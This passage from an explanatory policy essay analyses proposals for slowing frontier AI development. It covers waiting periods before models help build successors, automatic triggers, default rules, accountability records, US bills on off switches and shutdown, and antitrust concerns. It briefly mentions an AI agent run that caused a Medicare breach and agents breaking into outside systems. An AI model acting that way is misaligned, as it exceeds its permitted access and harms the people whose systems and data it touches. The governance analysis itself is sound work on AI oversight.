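| 5 | 308 | 355 | 47 days |
| 6 | 348 | 403 | 55 days |

Without a wait, model 2 helps researchers finish model 3 in 80 days. With one, they work at the old speed for 60 days, which leaves half of the work, and finish the rest in 40 days at the new speed. The wait has cost them 20 days. In general, if the wait ends before they finish the next model,

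delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

Four 60-day waits total 240 days but would delay model 6 by only 55 days. Waits of 14 days, the length Anthropic has adopted for itself, would delay it by 13 days. Even a permanent ban on using models 2 to 5 for research would delay model 6 by only 252 days, because people would continue the research with model 1.

The speeds in this example are invented, but a more detailed model gives a similar pattern. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

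The wait before a new model begins work on its successor may be more useful as time for inspection. METR's visit to Anthropic took 78 days, so an examination of that depth would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. If the examiners found something alarming, the agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei's wait is therefore much stronger when combined with his second principle, the power to block a model.

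Developers could also weaken the rule by releasing many slightly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. The same researchers may use a new model to fix a security flaw and, on the same day, to make training more efficient. Amodei himself describes a broad spectrum between writing code to filter data and building a successor without human involvement. An inspector would need access to the company's usage records to tell which work broke the rule, so violations would be much harder to detect than a merger.

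Developers have little incentive to adopt a long wait alone. Anthropic's wait is 14 days, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. A law requiring longer waits would remove the pressure from competitors within the United States, but not from those in China.

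### Triggers fixed in advance

Legislators can also agree on a response before they need it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance. American exchanges introduced these halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the main share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020 without anyone having to call a meeting.

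China's experience was worse. In January 2016 the country introduced a rule that halted trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day when it fell 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which may have pushed prices down faster. The market closed early twice within four days, and the regulator abandoned the scheme.

An AI trigger could cause a similar rush. If a law halted training once AI did half of a company's research, a company at 45 per cent might hurry to finish its next model. Companies would gain less by rushing if the trigger imposed a mild restriction first and a stricter one later.

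AI's capabilities are also harder to measure than a share index, which everyone can see has fallen by 7 per cent. METR thought Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until 10 November. A trigger that takes almost four months of argument to apply is not automatic, so legislators would do better to use events that are easier to verify, such as an agent breaking into an outside system or a company exceeding a set amount of computing power.

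### Defaults when an agency is late

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, who runs the AI Accountability Project newsletter, proposes a law that sets firm deadlines for regulators, with default rules that take effect when an agency misses one. Congress did this for hazardous waste.

The Environmental Protection Agency was about two years late with its main rules under a 1976 law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress set a schedule for new standards on how companies must treat waste before burying it. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies would be banned from burying the remaining untreated waste. The agency issued the last large set of standards that month. Companies had a reason to help it finish, because the ban would have hurt them most.

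Senator Mark Kelly's framework for AI would give expert agencies six months to publish safety standards. If they miss the deadline, a default rule could bar developers from using new frontier models for their own research until the standards appear. Regulators would not have to persuade Congress to act again, and companies would gain nothing by obstructing them.

A default can also favour the developer. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, a company could sell a drug if the agency did not object in time, so delay by a less determined reviewer would have led to the drug's approval.

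Under a strict default, officials may rush out poor standards to meet the deadline, or a legislature may postpone the deadline under pressure from industry, as the EU has done with parts of its AI Act. An administration that opposes AI could also stall on purpose, turning a temporary restriction into a ban. A default that expires after, say, a year unless Congress renews it would limit this danger, but it would also give companies a reason to wait.

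### A named person and two clocks

Some changes need no new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person responsible for every consequential decision about a frontier model. Before the company acts, it would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior employees could object without hurting their chances of promotion.

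Under this proposal, one identifiable person at OpenAI would have been responsible for the 27 June decision to let the hacking test continue, and would have recorded any objection to it. The record might have led that person to ask more questions, and it would have shown investigators immediately what the staff had considered, but it would not have stopped the test by itself.

Naming people could also make them too cautious, as fear of blame does to drug officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that reviewers should judge the decision rather than its outcome. Anyone who disclosed the evidence and answered objections in writing would have a defence if the result was bad. They compare the alternative to a surgeon who keeps death rates low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

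Another proposal is for developers to publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If a company builds a new model every 150 days and a thorough check takes 78, the checkers can keep up. If AI halves the building time to 75 days and a check still takes 78, they fall three days further behind with every model. The figures would warn the public before a backlog became large. But a company could shorten the checking time by checking less, so an outsider would have to define what a complete check includes.

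Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish these figures and names first, then sign a contract that gives an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system, and finally come under a law. They insist that somebody test this authority, because it may fail when needed if nobody has ever used it. This order is sensible for a company that wants to begin next week, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will ever reach the second step.

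### Regulation at machine speed

If AI speeds up developers, it might speed up regulators too. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes quickly. They want AI systems and institutions to work from a much richer record of what people value, so that both can apply those values to new cases sooner.

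Companies and markets now rely largely on people's choices to judge what they value. A person who wants meaningful contact with friends keeps scrolling through a social network. The network counts the scrolling as engagement and investors see it as revenue, but by then nobody can tell whether the person valued the time or regretted it. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from impulses and record the reasons behind them. A regulator could then trace a decision about a new technology back to something people had already endorsed.

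Suppose a citizens' assembly decided that no company may expose outsiders to a serious risk unless it can quickly undo the harm. An AI regulator could check a company's plan for a new training run against that principle in minutes and explain which part, if any, violates it, so legislators would not have to foresee every kind of training run.

The proposal is still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves a problem of legitimacy. People who endorsed the principle did not agree to every conclusion an AI draws from it. They may disagree about what counts as serious or quick, and voters cannot remove an AI that interprets their values badly. Having a person review each decision properly would remove much of the speed, but without that review the government gives the AI part of its authority to keep developers from taking it.

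Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they have values and interests of their own. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that an AI workforce that simply obeyed would remove that restraint. It suggests giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. This would help with legitimacy, but the fast regulator would have to wait for Congress to approve it at Congress's usual speed.

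For now, it seems safer to use AI systems only to search a developer's records for unauthorised access or hidden training runs, and to let people decide what to do about the findings. OpenAI had to review billions of agent runs to find the Medicare breach, too many for human staff to read. The regulator would still need to ensure that its AI tools did not share the blind spots of the models they were inspecting.

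### Bills in Congress and a report in California

By the end of November, American politicians had proposed several of these measures. The table follows Kornbluh's summary.

| Proposal | Main measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Casar and Sanders | Ban recursive self-improvement | Proposed, not law |
| Lieu and Moran | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models | Proposed, not law |
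| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use; companies report incidents and are liable for foreseeable injuries | Bill, not law |
| Kelly | Expert agencies set hazard levels and required safeguards within six months | Framework, not law |
| California expert report | Developers prove that they can shut models down; the state can order a shutdown; licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously | Recommendations to Governor Newsom, not law |

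The Beyer–Jacobs bill is the most relevant to a company that wants to use its new model to build the next one, because it covers broad internal use as well as release. The Casar–Sanders ban goes further but needs to define carefully what it prohibits. AI companies have for years used AI to make their chips more efficient, and a ban covering all such work would be much broader than its name suggests. A pause requires an off switch, but having one doesn't settle who decides to use it.

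Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. President Trump could still veto it. California may move sooner, but much will depend on who succeeds Governor Newsom in January.

### Is a coordinated slowdown a cartel?

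Competitors who agree to produce less can raise prices, and the antitrust suit against the leading AI companies rests on a similar suspicion. Companies have also agreed to hold back technology that could protect the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

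AI developers who privately agreed to train more slowly could break antitrust law, even if their motive was safety. American engineers argued that their professional society's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. A court could reject the AI developers' argument for the same reason. A slowdown might also benefit them financially, since each could save billions on computers without losing ground to the others.

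Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing a slowdown itself. If it required every developer to wait 90 days, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. Antitrust law even allows American companies to lobby for such a law together. Congress could also permit limited coordination under supervision. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate without breaking antitrust law. An AI exemption could cover only safety tests and limits on training, forbid any discussion of prices, let officials attend the meetings and expire on a fixed date.

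Under Amodei's statutory wait, consumers would still get better models later, but a public body would have judged the delay worthwhile, and voters could hold that body responsible. The cartel objection is therefore much weaker against his proposal than against the industry's private talks about pace, where it is strong.

### Can incumbents write fair rules?

Companies that help write a law may favour the parts that suit them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this pattern in a framework that OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic published its own in June. OpenAI's framework describes preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws, in much more detail than how to measure dangerous capabilities, define thresholds or set up assessors. OpenAI could get relief from state rules quickly while policymakers spent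 years building the system meant to replace them.

Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A bill of $10 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Established developers may welcome a rule that costs them little and keeps newcomers out.

A licence that requires expensive tests protects incumbents if it applies to everyone. A wait before using the most capable models does the opposite, because it restrains the leader while followers with weaker models keep going. Amodei's proposed wait would use up some of Anthropic's lead over smaller developers, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to exclude them. His second and fifth principles deserve more suspicion, unless the law limits them to companies at the frontier.

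Amodei has also taken positions that protect incumbents less. Mowshowitz, often a critic, agrees with him that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Kornbluh would go further by giving the regulator its own source of funding and letting citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules. To escape the rules, a company would then have to influence many people instead of perhaps just one friendly official.

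Even a regulator with independent funding is not independent of the president. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into law, so that a court can order a reluctant agency to carry them out. Such specific requirements also reduce the agency's freedom to adapt, so Congress could put the duty to wait and the power to stop a model in the statute and let the agency adjust the tests and the length of the wait as AI changes.
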